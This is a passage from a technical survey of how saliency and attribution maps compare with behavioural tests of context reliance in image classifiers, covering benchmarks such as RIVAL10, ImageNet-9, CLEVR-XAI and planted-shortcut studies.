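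The total change that noise makes to a region depends on the region's area. If an object fills 14% of a picture, the context has about six times as many pixels, so noise with the same *σ* makes a total change there that is about 2.5 times as large, measured as a root sum of squares. Scaling the noise to make the totals equal gives each object pixel about 2.5 times as much noise as each context pixel. Because both choices treat the regions unequally in some way, Moayeri and colleagues ran the experiment both ways. The trends were nearly identical, so region size is unlikely to explain their findings about training methods.

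Masks can also be incomplete. Sehwag and colleagues found ImageNet pictures in which the annotations covered only some of the ants, so removing the annotated object left other ants behind. They discarded pictures whose object filled less than 5% or more than 70% of the frame, and compared networks with one another rather than relying on absolute accuracies. Xiao and colleagues removed leftover objects from their test pictures by hand, which is slower but makes the absolute accuracies easier to interpret.

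### Photographs that need no editing

Real photographs of unusual combinations avoid artificial edges and fills. *Spurious Features Everywhere* (2022) introduces Spurious ImageNet, a set of photographs that show a context cue without the object. For the garden spider, such a photograph would be a web with no spider. The measure is the probability that a network gives a higher class score to a random picture of the class than to a random picture of the cue alone, so it is 1 if the network always separates the two. All the networks trained only on the standard 1,000-class ImageNet relied heavily on the cues, so the problem seems to come more from the training pictures than from any one network design.

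*SpurLens* (2025) extends the idea to multimodal language models, which answer questions about pictures. For each of 100 ImageNet classes, GPT-4 proposed 32 possible cues, and the test measured how much better a model recognised the object in pictures with the cue than without it. For the tench, a freshwater fish, the largest gap was 22 points for Llama 3.2 and 5.3 points for GPT-4o mini, both with reeds as the cue.

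The largest of 32 gaps tends to be large even when no cue matters. If a model recognises 90% of the pictures and each group has 50 pictures, the difference between two groups varies by chance with a standard deviation of 6 points. The largest of 32 independent differences would then average about 12 points. GPT-4o mini's gap for the tench could easily be due to chance, but a gap of 22 points is harder to explain that way. Measuring the chosen cue again on new pictures would show whether its effect is real.

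Unedited photographs with and without a cue can differ in other ways, a problem that edits avoid. *Corner Cases* (2025) reports that ImageNet objects tend to be large and central, and that context cues tend to be stronger where objects are small or off-centre. A network might therefore fail on a picture with an unhelpful scene because the object is hard to see, or appear to depend on a cue that merely accompanies small objects.

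Hard ImageNet provides object masks for classes with strong context cues, so researchers can edit the images in which a classifier is most likely to rely on context. In 15 ImageNet classes studied by Singla and colleagues, workers judged that all five of the most predictive neurons responded to something other than the object. For classes like these, researchers can remove the object and measure how much accuracy remains, then restore it and change the scene instead. Each comparison uses the same photographs, so the object's size and position stay fixed.

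## Comparing attribution with behaviour in existing image classifiers

If the context share measures reliance on context, networks with higher shares should lose more accuracy when the context changes. The same should hold for classes within a network and for pictures within a class. Any one of these predictions can hold while the others fail.

### Pictures, classes and networks

In these made-up results, two networks label the same ships and dogs, first in their own scenes and then in mismatched ones.

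| | Network 1: context share | Network 1: accuracy loss | Network 2: context share | Network 2: accuracy loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ships | 0.50 | 20 points | 0.50 | 30 points |
| Dogs | 0.20 | 5 points | 0.20 | 15 points |
| Average | 0.35 | 12.5 points | 0.35 | 22.5 points |

Within each network, the class with the higher attribution share loses more accuracy. But one network loses nearly twice as much accuracy as the other, even though their average shares are the same. The attribution maps would help someone decide which classes to test, but not which network to use.

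Context share predicts behavioural loss less well for single pictures than for class averages because both measures are noisy. Suppose both contain the same class effect, with variance 1, and each has independent noise with variance 9. Across pictures, their correlation is 1/(1 + 9) = 0.10. Averaging 100 pictures per class cuts the noise variance to 0.09, which raises the correlation across classes to 1/1.09 = 0.92. A high correlation between class averages is therefore not evidence that the attribution map of a single picture is reliable.

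For a single picture, a change of label is also a coarse measure, because it has only two outcomes: changed or unchanged. Moayeri and colleagues define a single-picture version of RFS, called iRFS, which replaces the two accuracies with the probabilities of the true class under context noise and object noise. It gives each picture a value between −1 and 1 that can be plotted against the picture's object share.

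### Statistics and controls

Pearson's correlation, the usual choice, would stay the same if every context share were 0.3 too high. When both measures run from 0 to 1, the root mean square difference between them reveals such an offset. A rank correlation helps when one network or class lies far from the rest. Neither coefficient is very informative for a handful of networks. With five, a rank correlation of at least 0.9 or at most −0.9 occurs by chance about 8% of the time.

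Object size can create a correlation between measures that otherwise have nothing in common, because it affects both the object share and the total noise on the object. The partial correlation removes the linear effect of the object's area *a* from the object share *s* and the loss *l* under object noise:

*r*(*s*, *l* given *a*) = [*r*(*s*, *l*) − *r*(*s*, *a*) · *r*(*l*, *a*)] / √[(1 − *r*(*s*, *a*)²)(1 − *r*(*l*, *a*)²)]

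If the share and the loss correlate at 0.50 with each other and each correlates at 0.70 with area, their partial correlation controlling for area is 0.01/0.51, or about 0.02. Area then accounts for almost all of their apparent agreement.

The networks being compared also need similar accuracy on ordinary pictures, because a weak network may do badly on edited pictures for reasons unrelated to context. *LeVLJEPA* (2026) runs a behavioural test on image encoders (networks that turn a picture into a list of numbers) with the same transformer design, the same training collection and closely matched ordinary accuracy. A simple classifier on top of each frozen encoder learns from original ImageNet-9 pictures and then labels edited ones. With the paper's own encoder, accuracy was 91.0% when objects appeared in scenes from their own class and 79.8% when they appeared in random scenes. The paper reports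 that this encoder was less sensitive to the change of scene than the others, which differences in general skill are unlikely to explain.

### Similar maps and different noise results on RIVAL10

Moayeri and colleagues computed Grad-CAM maps for the networks whose RFS they had measured on RIVAL10. They kept the pixels scoring above half the maximum and calculated the IoU between those pixels and the object mask. The average IoU was similar across networks even though their RFS differed widely.

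They repeated the comparison with four other measures: the difference in mean pixel score between object and context, average precision (which treats the scores as a detector of object pixels), the object share, and the fraction of the object covered by the pixels that hold 75% of the attribution. No clear separation between networks held across all five measures, and the differences that appeared were often in the opposite direction to those in RFS.

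| Group of networks | RFS | Grad-CAM alignment with the object |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarially trained ResNets | Lowest of all groups | High |
| DeiT, transformers trained on heavily altered copies of ImageNet pictures | Much lower than ViT | High |
| ViT, transformers trained on a larger collection | High under strong noise | Generally low |
| CLIP transformers | Lower than ViT | Consistently low |

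DeiT scored higher than ViT on Grad-CAM alignment but lower on RFS. Only the CLIP transformers were low on both. These results are good evidence that Grad-CAM alignment does not rank networks by their sensitivity to noise in the context. They don't show the same for other attribution methods, because Moayeri and colleagues used only Grad-CAM.

The study controlled for accuracy only loosely. All the networks exceeded 90% on unaltered pictures, but their error rates ranged from 0.3% to 8.2%. The adversarially trained ResNet50 scored 93.8% and the standard one 99.1%. Accuracy is an unlikely explanation for the low RFS, however, because a ResNet50 trained against weaker attacks scored 97.3%, and the strength of the attacks had little effect on RFS.

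Comparing classes gave a different result from comparing networks. Both RFS and alignment varied strongly by class, and ships and birds had low RFS in many networks. When Moayeri and colleagues sorted pictures by the difference in mean score between object and context, the pictures at the bottom showed that the networks were using water and coasts for ships, and twigs and branches for birds. RFS shows that the context matters, but the map is needed to show which part of it.

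Some of the agreement between classes may come from object size. Moayeri and colleagues suspect that birds and ships have small masks, since those classes scored higher on the one measure that favours small objects. When they gave both regions the same total noise, the differences between classes shrank slightly but remained substantial. Size is therefore probably a contributor rather than the main cause.

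### Changed contexts, accuracy losses and context shares

Adhikari and Mopuri studied how accuracy and attribution change when the context changes but the object stays the same. They tested two ResNet50s, a ResNet101, an EfficientNet (another convolutional design) and a vision transformer. One ResNet50, called IN9L, was trained only on the nine ImageNet-9 classes, and the other was trained on all of ImageNet. The EfficientNet was trained first on ImageNet-21k, a much larger dataset, and then on ImageNet.

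The five attribution methods were Grad-CAM, Grad-CAM++, Score-CAM, guided backpropagation and FullGrad. Guided backpropagation passes the gradient back through the network and discards negative values on the way. FullGrad combines gradients from every layer.

To test changed contexts, they used the Only-FG, Mixed-Same, Mixed-Rand and Mixed-Next versions of 3,602 ImageNet-9 pictures. They added perturbations such as fog and blur to these pictures and to ImageNet-CS, a larger set of 10,149 pictures that covers many more classes.

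| Network | Original accuracy | Mean loss, changed context | Mean loss, perturbed context | Background gap | Context share, Score-CAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 95.9% | 10.0 points | 2.5 points | 5.8 points | Below 40% |
| ResNet50-IN9L | 95.8% | 14.9 points | 5.4 points | 14.5 points | Above 60% |
| ResNet101 | 96.9% | 8.6 points | 2.3 points | 5.3 points | – |
| EfficientNet | 95.4% | 15.0 points | 3.7 points | 9.4 points | – |
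| Vision transformer | 96.5% | 11.4 points | 2.2 points | 5.6 points | – |

The background gap is calculated from each network's accuracies on same-class and random scenes. The main text gives average context shares for only two of the networks, too few to establish a correlation between context share and loss of accuracy. IN9L has both the higher share and the larger loss, so the two measures agree, but they would rank two networks the same way half the time by chance.

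The two shares also describe different outputs. Adhikari and Mopuri explained each network's top prediction, which is one of nine broad classes for IN9L and one of 1,000 specific classes for the other ResNet50. Evidence for "bird" may be spread over more of a picture than evidence for a particular species.

Adhikari and Mopuri conclude that training on larger datasets reduces reliance on context. EfficientNet doesn't fit this conclusion, because it had the larger pre-training collection and the largest mean loss of the five networks. Comparing the two ResNet50s doesn't isolate the effect of dataset size, since they also differ in the number and breadth of their classes. In Xiao and colleagues' tests, neither factor explained much of a similar gap between networks.

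EfficientNet's rank depends partly on the behavioural measure. It lost 9.2 points even when the new scene came from the object's own class, compared with 5.1 for IN9L, which means that much of its mean loss did not come from a mismatched class. By the background gap, IN9L relies on context most, at 14.5 points, followed by EfficientNet at 9.4. EfficientNet's gap is still well above the ordinary ResNet50's 5.8, so the claim about dataset size fails on both measures.

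When the context was changed, accuracy fell but the average context share stayed fairly stable. Attribution still appears to be connected with errors when individual pictures are compared. For ResNet50, misclassified pictures had context shares about 20% higher than correctly classified ones on ImageNet-9, and about 10% higher on ImageNet-CS.

The two findings are compatible. ResNet50's error rate rose from 4.1% on original pictures to 17.9% with scenes from the next class. If misclassified pictures have shares 20 percentage points higher than correctly classified ones, the additional errors raise the average share by 0.138 × 20, or 2.8 points. The average over all pictures would therefore change little even if share and error were strongly linked.

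The link is not clear-cut, because the map for a misclassified picture is computed for the wrong label. For example, an object pasted into an insect's scene may be labelled as an insect because of the scene. The context share can then rise simply because the map is for a different class. Comparing maps of the true class for both correctly classified and misclassified pictures would avoid this problem.

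The context share can also be high when the context contains almost nothing. With a black context, the average share exceeded 30%, and white noise or a uniform mean colour gave similar results in both convolutional networks and transformers. ResNet50's average was below 40% in every condition, so its shares for real and black contexts differed by less than ten points. A black context reveals the object's outline, so some of the attribution there could be genuine, but the absolute share is a poor estimate of how much the network uses scenery.

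### Concepts in detection and segmentation networks

The clearest numerical agreement between attribution and behaviour comes from networks that locate objects. *Revealing Hidden Context Bias in Segmentation and Object Detection through Concept-specific Explanations* (Dreyer, Achtibat and colleagues, 2022) studied two segmentation networks, which label every pixel, and two detectors, which draw a box around each object. It treated each channel inside a network as a concept, such as the pattern of a giraffe's skin. Its method, L-CRP, runs LRP for one detected object and lets relevance through one channel at a time, which gives a separate map for each concept.

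A concept's context score is the fraction of its positive attribution that falls outside the object's mask or box, averaged over detections. To check it, they altered the background with noise, grey or random colours, at full and half strength, and measured how the concept's total relevance *R* changed:

background sensitivity = |*R*(original) − *R*(altered)| / max(|*R*(original)|, |*R*(altered)|)

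A concept whose relevance falls from 10 to 4 has a sensitivity of 0.6. The next table compares L-CRP context scores with scores from two coarser maps inside the network, one of relevance and one of activation (how strongly the channel responds).

| Network | L-CRP | Relevance inside the network | Activation inside the network |
|---|---|---|---|
| UNet, segmentation | 0.55 | 0.53 | 0.50 |
| DeepLabV3+, segmentation | 0.68 | 0.67 | 0.63 |
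| YOLOv5, detection | 0.80 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| YOLOv6, detection | 0.71 | 0.70 | 0.66 |
| Root mean square difference | 0.17 | 0.20 | 0.40 |

The first four rows are correlations with background sensitivity. Based on the squared L-CRP correlations, the context score accounts for 30% to 64% of the variation in sensitivity. Activation would look like a reasonable substitute on correlation alone, since it correlates almost as well, but its root mean square difference is more than twice as large because it overestimates context. For example, a channel for giraffe skin responds to every giraffe in the picture, including those outside the box in question.

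This agreement shows less than a match between attribution and accuracy would. The context score and the sensitivity both come from LRP relevance, so an error in LRP could affect both in the same way. A concept can also lose relevance while the network still classifies the object correctly.

Dreyer and colleagues tested in a few cases whether changing the context changed the output. Dog concepts contributed to the detection of frisbees, and when they removed a dog from a picture by inpainting, YOLOv6 missed the frisbee. Switching off the dog concepts lowered the frisbee score by about 6% in pictures with a dog and had no significant effect in pictures without one. Switching off person concepts affected surfboard detections more than switching off surfboard concepts affected person detections. This matches the training data, where 97% of surfboards appear with a person but only 5% of people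 appear with a surfboard. The inpainting result is a single example, but attribution also predicted that switching off the dog concepts would lower the frisbee score.

### Gradients in adversarially trained networks

The look of a saliency map can be misleading when judging what an adversarially trained network relies on. *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (2026) reports that these networks' gradients are often visibly sharper and sparser than those of standard networks, and that earlier researchers connected this with better alignment and more use of shape. But adversarially trained networks have lower RFS than standard ones.

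The sparsity can be explained without reference to objects. For a linear score Σ*w*ᵢ*x*ᵢ, an attacker who may change every pixel by up to *ε* can shift the score by at most *ε* · Σ|*w*ᵢ|. Training against that attacker therefore penalises the sum of the absolute weights. This penalty tends to push many weights to exactly zero, and the weights are the gradients of the score with respect to the pixels.

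Lunk, Garreau and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity of Adversarially-Trained Neural Networks*, prove a related result for networks with two layers. They analyse a training objective that is close to adversarial training and coincides with it for some loss functions. As the training set and the network grow and *ε* shrinks at a suitable rate, the solutions approach a classifier with the lowest possible error. Among such classifiers, the objective favours one with a small value of

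average of Σ|∂*f*/∂*x*ᵢ| over the data + *α* · (complexity of *f*).

In their experiments, gradients were also smaller in absolute value and sparser after adversarial training. The penalty formula does not include the object mask, so a gradient map concentrated on a few pixels of shoreline satisfies it as well as one concentrated on a gull's beak. A sparse map is therefore weak evidence that the classifier relies on the object. The proof covers only two-layer networks, but it explains sparsity without assuming that the network attends to objects.

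*Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness* (Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi, 2022) also offers an explanation for the lower RFS. It analyses a linear model in which only the object features determine the answer, while the context features correlate with them. In a simplified version, one object feature and one context feature always take the same value. A classifier with a weight of 1 on the object feature alone then makes the same predictions as one with a weight of 0.5 on each feature, but the two differ in how much an attacker can change their output.

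| What the attack limits to *ε* | Largest shift with weights (1, 0) | Largest shift with weights (0.5, 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of absolute changes (ℓ₁) | *ε* | 0.50*ε* |
| Root sum of squared changes (ℓ₂) | *ε* | 0.71*ε* |
| Largest change to any feature (ℓ∞) | *ε* | *ε* |

Under the first two limits, using the context makes the classifier harder to attack because the attacker has to divide a fixed budget between two features. The third limit lets the attacker change every feature by *ε*, so spreading the weight doesn't help. Using the context does help under this limit if the context feature has a larger scale. If it is three times as large as the object feature, a weight of 1/3 on the context alone gives the same predictions and reduces the largest shift to *ε*/3.

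Tests on twenty adversarially trained networks and five benchmarks, including ImageNet-9 and Waterbirds, mostly fitted this account. These networks relied on backgrounds more than standard ones did, especially when trained against ℓ₂ attacks. Networks trained against ℓ∞ attacks were an exception on Salient ImageNet, where they had high relative core sensitivity. According to the paper, this is because the more varied images in that dataset weaken the context cues.

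Adversarial training can make gradients sparser while also increasing reliance on context. The RIVAL10 results for adversarially trained networks show a similar conflict between attribution and behaviour within one study, although Grad-CAM maps don't directly measure the alignment of pixel gradients.

Averages over classes also hide large differences between classes in these networks. *Adaptive Causal Alignment for High-Confidence Adversarial Training* (2026) removed the background and found large drops in accuracy for some classes, but small drops or gains for others. It interprets both small drops and gains as signs of a spurious background. A gain does suggest that the background had been misleading the network, but a small drop may only mean that the network hardly needed it.

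### Recent transformers and vision-language models

Agarwal and colleagues tested 18 variants of CLIP and the related SigLIP family, the largest set of networks with figures for both behaviour and attribution. They took 50 photographs from each of 33 ImageNet classes and used an image-editing model to produce 20 versions of each photograph with different backgrounds. They then used their attribution method, CCI, to classify each network's errors as object-driven or background-driven.

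| Network and training data | Accuracy on changed backgrounds | Errors classed as background-driven | Background-driven errors per 100 pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/32, DataComp | 55.8% | 23.6% | 10.4 |
| ViT-B/16, DataComp | 55.7% | 14.2% | 6.3 |
| ViT-B/32, OpenAI | 47.9% | 14.0% | 7.3 |
| SigLIP2 ViT-B/32, WebLI | 54.8% | 36.0% | 16.3 |
| ViT-H, 378 pixels, DFN-5B | 65.2% | 15.9% | 5.5 |

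The first two networks have almost the same accuracy, but attribution traces far more of one network's errors to the background. Across all 18 networks, the Pearson correlation between the accuracy and error columns is 0.03, and the rank correlation is 0.31. Without the SigLIP2 network in the table, the Pearson correlation rises to 0.38. If accuracy and attribution both measured reliance on the background, these correlations should be clearly negative.

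The two may not measure the same thing, though. Accuracy on changed backgrounds also depends on general skill, such as telling a chimpanzee from a siamang. Agarwal and colleagues class most errors as confusions of that kind or other object-driven mistakes. A fairer behavioural measure would be how much each network's accuracy drops from the original pictures to the changed ones. For OpenAI's ViT-B/16, the drop averaged 23.8 points, with almost none in some classes and more than 50 points in others.

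Agarwal and colleagues make a similar point about CounterAnimals, a benchmark of easy and hard animal photographs in which the hard ones are meant to have unusual backgrounds. CLIP mislabelled 32.1% of the easy pictures and 46.6% of the hard ones. CCI attributed 6.2% of the errors on easy pictures and 7.3% of those on hard pictures to the background. These amount to 2.0 and 3.4 errors per 100 pictures, so background-driven errors account for only about a tenth of the 14.5-point difference. This calculation assumes that CCI attributed each error correctly, but the background can still determine which of two similar animals CLIP chooses when most of the attribution map lies on the animal.

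Comparisons by patch size give some evidence that attribution and behaviour agree. On RIVAL10, transformers with 32-pixel patches had lower RFS than those with 16-pixel patches. In Agarwal and colleagues' results, the 32-pixel networks also had more background-driven errors in the DataComp and SigLIP2 families, although the SigLIP2 networks also differed in image resolution. The two OpenAI networks showed a slight difference in the opposite direction, with 14.0% for 32-pixel patches and 15.6% for 16-pixel patches.

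Their results for small objects need a control for size. Shrinking the object roughly doubled the proportion of background-driven errors in most networks, which they interpreted as increased reliance on the background. But a map that highlighted a random 30% of the picture would have the same IoU with the object and the background if the object filled half the picture. If the object filled a tenth, the map's IoU would be 0.08 with the object and 0.29 with the background, so some of the increase could come from the scoring rule.

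*Saliency-R1* (2026) reports a case where attribution and behavioural tests agree. It trains a vision-language model with a reward for well-aligned attribution maps, then adds noise to one region at a time. Compared with the original model, the model trained with this reward lost more accuracy from noise on the object and less from noise on the background. We would expect this from the change in attribution, but the result comes from a model whose maps the researchers had deliberately altered.

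The broadest recent behavioural test covers 35 convolutional networks, transformers and vision-language models. In *How Far Is Too Far?*, Bersch, Tran and Roig (2026) pasted objects into inpainted scenes at increasing distances from the scene's original class. They defined the distance between two classes as one minus the cosine of the angle between their weight vectors in a classifier's final layer, and combined the distances from ten classifiers. Average accuracy fell by 9 to 19 points from the closest pairings to the furthest, and it fell for every network. With some backgrounds, more often those of human surroundings, accuracy rose with distance.

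They also examined what individual patches contained in one transformer, ViT-B/16, by applying the network's final classifier to its internal representation of each patch, a technique called the logit lens. In some misclassified pictures, which they call "found-but-lost", the classifier still gave the object's class for many patches. The correct class was among the top five in 98.7% of these cases. In the last layer, the evidence in the patches moved further towards the object, while the token that determines the label moved away from it.

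Bersch and colleagues found that most of the fall in accuracy came from pictures in which few patches pointed to the object. The logit lens shows what a patch would predict by itself, which can differ from its contribution to the final label. Still, some pictures show that a network can have clear evidence of the object in the right place and mislabel it after the context changes.

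## Testing attribution on classifiers whose dependence is known

When an attribution map and a behavioural test disagree about an ordinary classifier, it is hard to tell which is wrong, because nobody knows for certain what the classifier uses. Researchers can avoid this problem by building or training classifiers whose dependence they control. Any attribution to a region that cannot affect the output is then a false alarm, and any region that affects the output but is left blank on the map is a missed dependence. A method can avoid one of these errors well and the other badly, so it helps to count them separately.

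### Grids in which only one photograph counts

In *Towards Better Understanding Attribution Methods*, Rao, Böhle and Schiele arranged four photographs in a 2-by-2 grid and rebuilt the network so that only the top-left one could affect the score they explained. They passed each photograph separately through the convolutional layers and gave each its own copy of the final classifying layers. The explained score comes from the top-left copy, which has no connection to the other three photographs, so any attribution on them must be wrong. Their measure is the share of positive attribution in the top-left cell, which is 1 for a perfect map and 0.25 for a uniform one. They put another photograph of the same class in the bottom-right cell to catch methods that highlight anything resembling the class.

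The result would be less clear for an ordinary network. If a grid contains two breeds of dog, features of one can raise the other breed's score, so attribution on the "wrong" dog may be correct.

With the other cells disconnected, plain gradients, gradient × input, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation put almost all their attribution in the right cell. This was almost guaranteed, because the gradient in a disconnected cell is zero. On an ordinary grid, where all four photographs are connected, positive attribution from the same methods was nearly as likely to fall outside the right cell as inside it. After smoothing with a wide filter, integrated-gradients maps located the right cell better than Grad-CAM did. Much of the stray attribution was therefore probably noise that cancels out over larger areas.

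Grad-CAM failed the disconnected test by highlighting both photographs of the repeated class, because it averages the gradient over the grid. Suppose a feature map on a 2×2 grid responds to dogs with a strength of 4 in the top-left and bottom-right cells and 0 elsewhere. The gradient is 1 in the top-left cell and 0 in the other three. Grad-CAM multiplies the whole feature map by the average gradient, 0.25. Both dogs then get a score of 1, and the dog that affects the output has a share of only 0.50. Multiplying the gradient and the response separately in each cell would give scores of 4 and 0. Layer-CAM, a relative of Grad-CAM that skips the averaging, did not highlight both photographs.

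This false alarm matters less for an ordinary ResNet. Its class scores depend on the average of the last layer's features over all positions, so the gradient is the same at every position and averaging it loses no information. The network in the CLEVR-XAI experiments compares pairs of positions, which makes it more vulnerable. Arras and colleagues say this averaging is why Grad-CAM did even worse there than gradient × input.

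RISE hides random parts of a picture and credits the parts that are visible when the score is high. It gave noisy maps for about half the grids. A pixel in a disconnected cell gets credit whenever it happens to be visible together with the right photograph. Covering one patch at a time avoids this, because covering a disconnected cell doesn't change the score.

*Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations*, the extended version of the study, adds LRP, which also did well. But LRP can give different maps for two networks that compute the same function. According to the paper, it is therefore possible to construct an equivalent network in which LRP assigns relevance to the disconnected cells. A good result for LRP on one network may not hold for another with the same behaviour.

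Rao and colleagues note that their test cannot judge attribution inside the permitted cell. If the network recognises a dog by the surrounding lawn but the map highlights the dog, the map still gets a perfect score. The test can only detect attribution wrongly placed in the other cells.

### A network with weights set by hand

To check attribution inside a picture, the experimenter needs to know which pixels the network uses, and a carefully designed training set does not guarantee that knowledge. Zhang and colleagues trained a network on two pictures, each with one shape in the centre and another at the edge, and it labelled both correctly. When they showed it only the edge shapes, it was right every time. When they showed it only the central shapes, it was right half the time, which is chance. A map that gave the central shape no attribution would therefore have been correct, but an experimenter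 who assumed the network used both shapes would have marked it wrong.

They therefore set the weights of their colour-counting network by hand. It labels each picture by the target colour that covers the most pixels, and its basic part checks whether a whole number *x* is larger than *i*:

*I*₍>*i*₎(*x*) = max(0, max(0, *x* − *i*) − max(0, *x* − *i* − 1))

This gives 1 if *x* is larger than *i* and 0 otherwise. Subtracting the check for "larger than *N*" from the check for "larger than *N* − 1" gives 1 only when *x* equals *N*. A colour detector applies this equality check to each of red, green and blue, adds the three results, subtracts 2 and sets negative values to zero. The detector for the orange (255, 127, 0) outputs 3 − 2 = 1 for a pixel of that colour and 0 for a pixel that matches on only two channels. The remaining layers count the matches for each colour.

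Every pixel of a target colour therefore contributes equally. After softmax, pixels of the other target colours lower the class's probability, so the correct signs of the attributions are also known.

Zhang and colleagues measured precision, which falls when a map highlights irrelevant pixels, and recall, which falls when it misses relevant ones. They combined the two into an F1 score and required at least 0.5.

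| Method and setting | Result |
|---|---|
| Integrated gradients or occlusion, baseline equal to the true background | Pass |
| Integrated gradients or occlusion, black baseline | Fail |
| DeepSHAP, signs ignored | Pass |
| DeepSHAP, positive or negative scores taken separately | Fail |
| LIME, segments from the SAM program | Pass |
| LIME, segments from the Felzenszwalb program | Fail |
| Grad-CAM, positive evidence only | Pass |

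LIME gives one score to each segment of a picture, so a segment that covers part of a coloured patch and part of the background produces a false alarm even if LIME estimates the segment's effect accurately. Grad-CAM's maps are too coarse to compare fairly with exact pixels, so the test used a blurred version of the correct map, and Grad-CAM passed.

The pass mark, an F1 of 0.5, is lenient. A method with perfect recall reaches it with a precision of only 1/3, so it could pass with two thirds of its attribution on pixels that have no effect. Failing the test is therefore better evidence against a method than passing is for it, and Zhang and colleagues use the test that way. They also warn that their network does not fully resemble a trained one.

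The same network can be used to check the tests that researchers use to judge attribution maps. These tests often add or remove pixels and measure how the output changes, which may be unreliable if the edited picture contains colours that were absent from the network's training data. Zhang and colleagues made a second version of the network that responds unpredictably to unfamiliar colours, as a trained network might. They then compared how three such tests ranked attribution methods with the ranking based on the correct map.

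| Test | Rank correlation, normal network | Rank correlation, unpredictable network |
|---|---|---|
| Insert pixels, highest scores first | 0.42 | 0.02 |
| Delete pixels, highest scores first | 0.61 | 0.47 |
| Remove random sets of pixels and compare the effect with their summed scores | 0.81 | 0.65 |

The insertion test was useless for ranking attribution methods on the unpredictable network. So when a behavioural test and an attribution map disagree on an ordinary classifier, either the map or the test's edit to the image could be at fault.

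### Questions about a known object

CLEVR-XAI uses a trained network, so we can be less certain which pixels the network relies on. The benchmark instead controls the pictures and the questions. Each picture contains 3 to 10 objects placed at random on an uninformative grey surface, and 39,761 of the questions are about a single object, for example what the tiny cyan sphere is made of.

Misplaced attribution can fall on another object or on the empty surface. Arras and colleagues separated the two by computing a second share with a mask of all the objects. LRP, integrated gradients and excitation backpropagation each placed more than 0.90 of their attribution on objects. None of the other methods exceeded 0.73, so each put at least 0.27 on the empty surface, which could not have helped answer the question.

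Integrated gradients had a share of 0.71 on the object in question, with at least 0.19 on the wrong objects and less than 0.10 on the surface. Not all of the attribution outside the object is necessarily error. To find the tiny cyan sphere, a network may have to rule out a large cyan sphere, and attribution on the large one could correctly reflect that step. Attribution on the surface is harder to defend, although the surface next to an object helps show its outline. Arras and colleagues argue that outlines are a poor guide in the crowded scenes because objects often touch or overlap.

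They also checked whether the network used the right object. Colour is the one property that can be determined only from the object, so they repeated the analysis with colour questions alone. The shares for the three best methods rose by no more than 0.02. This supports the assumption that the network uses the intended object, but the check relies on the same attribution methods that the test is meant to evaluate.

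Shares tended to be higher for large objects and for answers to which the network gave a probability above 0.99999. A low share on a difficult question may therefore come from the network's uncertainty rather than a faulty method. Shares also depend on a method's settings. SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the picture, would have had a share at least 0.10 lower if Arras and colleagues had used the number of copies and amount of noise its inventors recommended.

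### Planted tags, stripes and blur

A test closer to everyday use involves planting a shortcut in the training data. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, planted three: a hospital tag, vertical stripes, and a blurred background. They used X-rays of hands labelled by bone age, X-rays of knees, and photographs of dog breeds. They paired each shortcut with a single class, for example by pasting the tag onto every hand X-ray of a child before puberty.

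They did not assume that the networks had learned the shortcut. Instead, they took pictures without the tag that the network assigned to some other class, added the tag, and counted how many switched to the tag's class:

shortcut score = (number that switch to the tag's class) / (number tested)

A network counted as a shortcut network if it scored above 0.85, and as a normal network if it scored below 0.1 for all three shortcuts and every class. This behavioural check answers the objection that a network may not learn what the experimenter intended.

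Adebayo and colleagues then compared attribution maps with the structural similarity index, which is 1 for identical images and close to 0 for unrelated ones. As a rule of thumb, they treat 0.2 to 0.4 as weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate, and anything above 0.75 as high. They used three main measures:

| Measure | Maps compared | Meaning of a high value |
|---|---|---|
| Known-shortcut detection | The shortcut network's map of a tagged picture, and an ideal map with all attribution on the tag | The method finds the shortcut |
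| False alarm | The normal and the shortcut network's maps of the same tagged picture | The method can suggest a dependence that is absent |
| Cause for concern | The normal and the shortcut network's maps of an untagged picture | Nothing in the map would alert a user to the shortcut |

A variant of the false-alarm measure compares the normal network's map with the ideal map. It is the easiest to interpret because it can be compared with the detection score. Each cell below gives the similarity between a network's map and the ideal map, first for the shortcut network and then for the normal one.

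| Method | Hand X-rays | Knee X-rays | Dog breeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.65 / 0.56 | 0.51 / 0.42 | 0.71 / 0.76 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66 / 0.53 | 0.49 / 0.48 | 0.76 / 0.73 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.67 / 0.46 | 0.47 / 0.41 | 0.79 / 0.77 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.81 / 0.61 | 0.76 / 0.63 | 0.88 / 0.81 |

All four methods could find a visible tag, and guided backpropagation had the highest detection scores. But they also marked the tag for networks that ignored it. On the dog photographs, the gradient maps of the normal network resembled the ideal map more closely than those of the shortcut network did, so a highlighted tag in such a map was almost no evidence of whether the network relied on it. Integrated gradients separated the two networks well on the hand X-rays, with a difference of 0.21, but hardly at all on the dog photographs, where the difference was 0.02.

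The detection scores can underrate a correct map. A high shortcut score means that adding the tag is usually enough to change the label, but the network may still use the bones when a tag is present. A correct map would then divide its attribution between the tag and the bones, and it would score below 1 against an ideal map that assigns attribution only to the tag.

The cause-for-concern measure covers the common case where the user doesn't know about the shortcut and has only ordinary pictures. For the tag, it was between 0.64 and 0.75 for guided backpropagation and between 0.32 and 0.42 for the other three methods. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that none of the methods would reveal the shortcut. The guided backpropagation scores support this, but by their own rule of thumb the other methods' maps were only weakly similar, so something had changed between the networks. However, maps from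 two normal networks trained separately might differ just as much, and we need that comparison to interpret the scores. A user would also have to guess from a picture without a tag that the difference was about tags, which seems close to impossible.

The methods were worse at revealing dependence on a blurred background. They did poorly on every measure, even when the blur was present in the picture and the researchers knew what to look for. Blur is the most relevant of the three shortcuts to context shares because it is the only one that involves the whole context region. The methods may have failed because blur is a relation between neighbouring pixels over a wide area, whereas a tag has sharp edges and a definite place. Even if a map highlighted the background, a user could not tell from it whether the network was responding to the scenery or to its sharpness.

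Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model before, whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use. Participants answered on a scale from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). Besides SmoothGrad maps, some participants saw results from TCAV, which measures how much a class score depends on a concept the user supplies, or a list of the most influential training pictures. The table gives median ratings.

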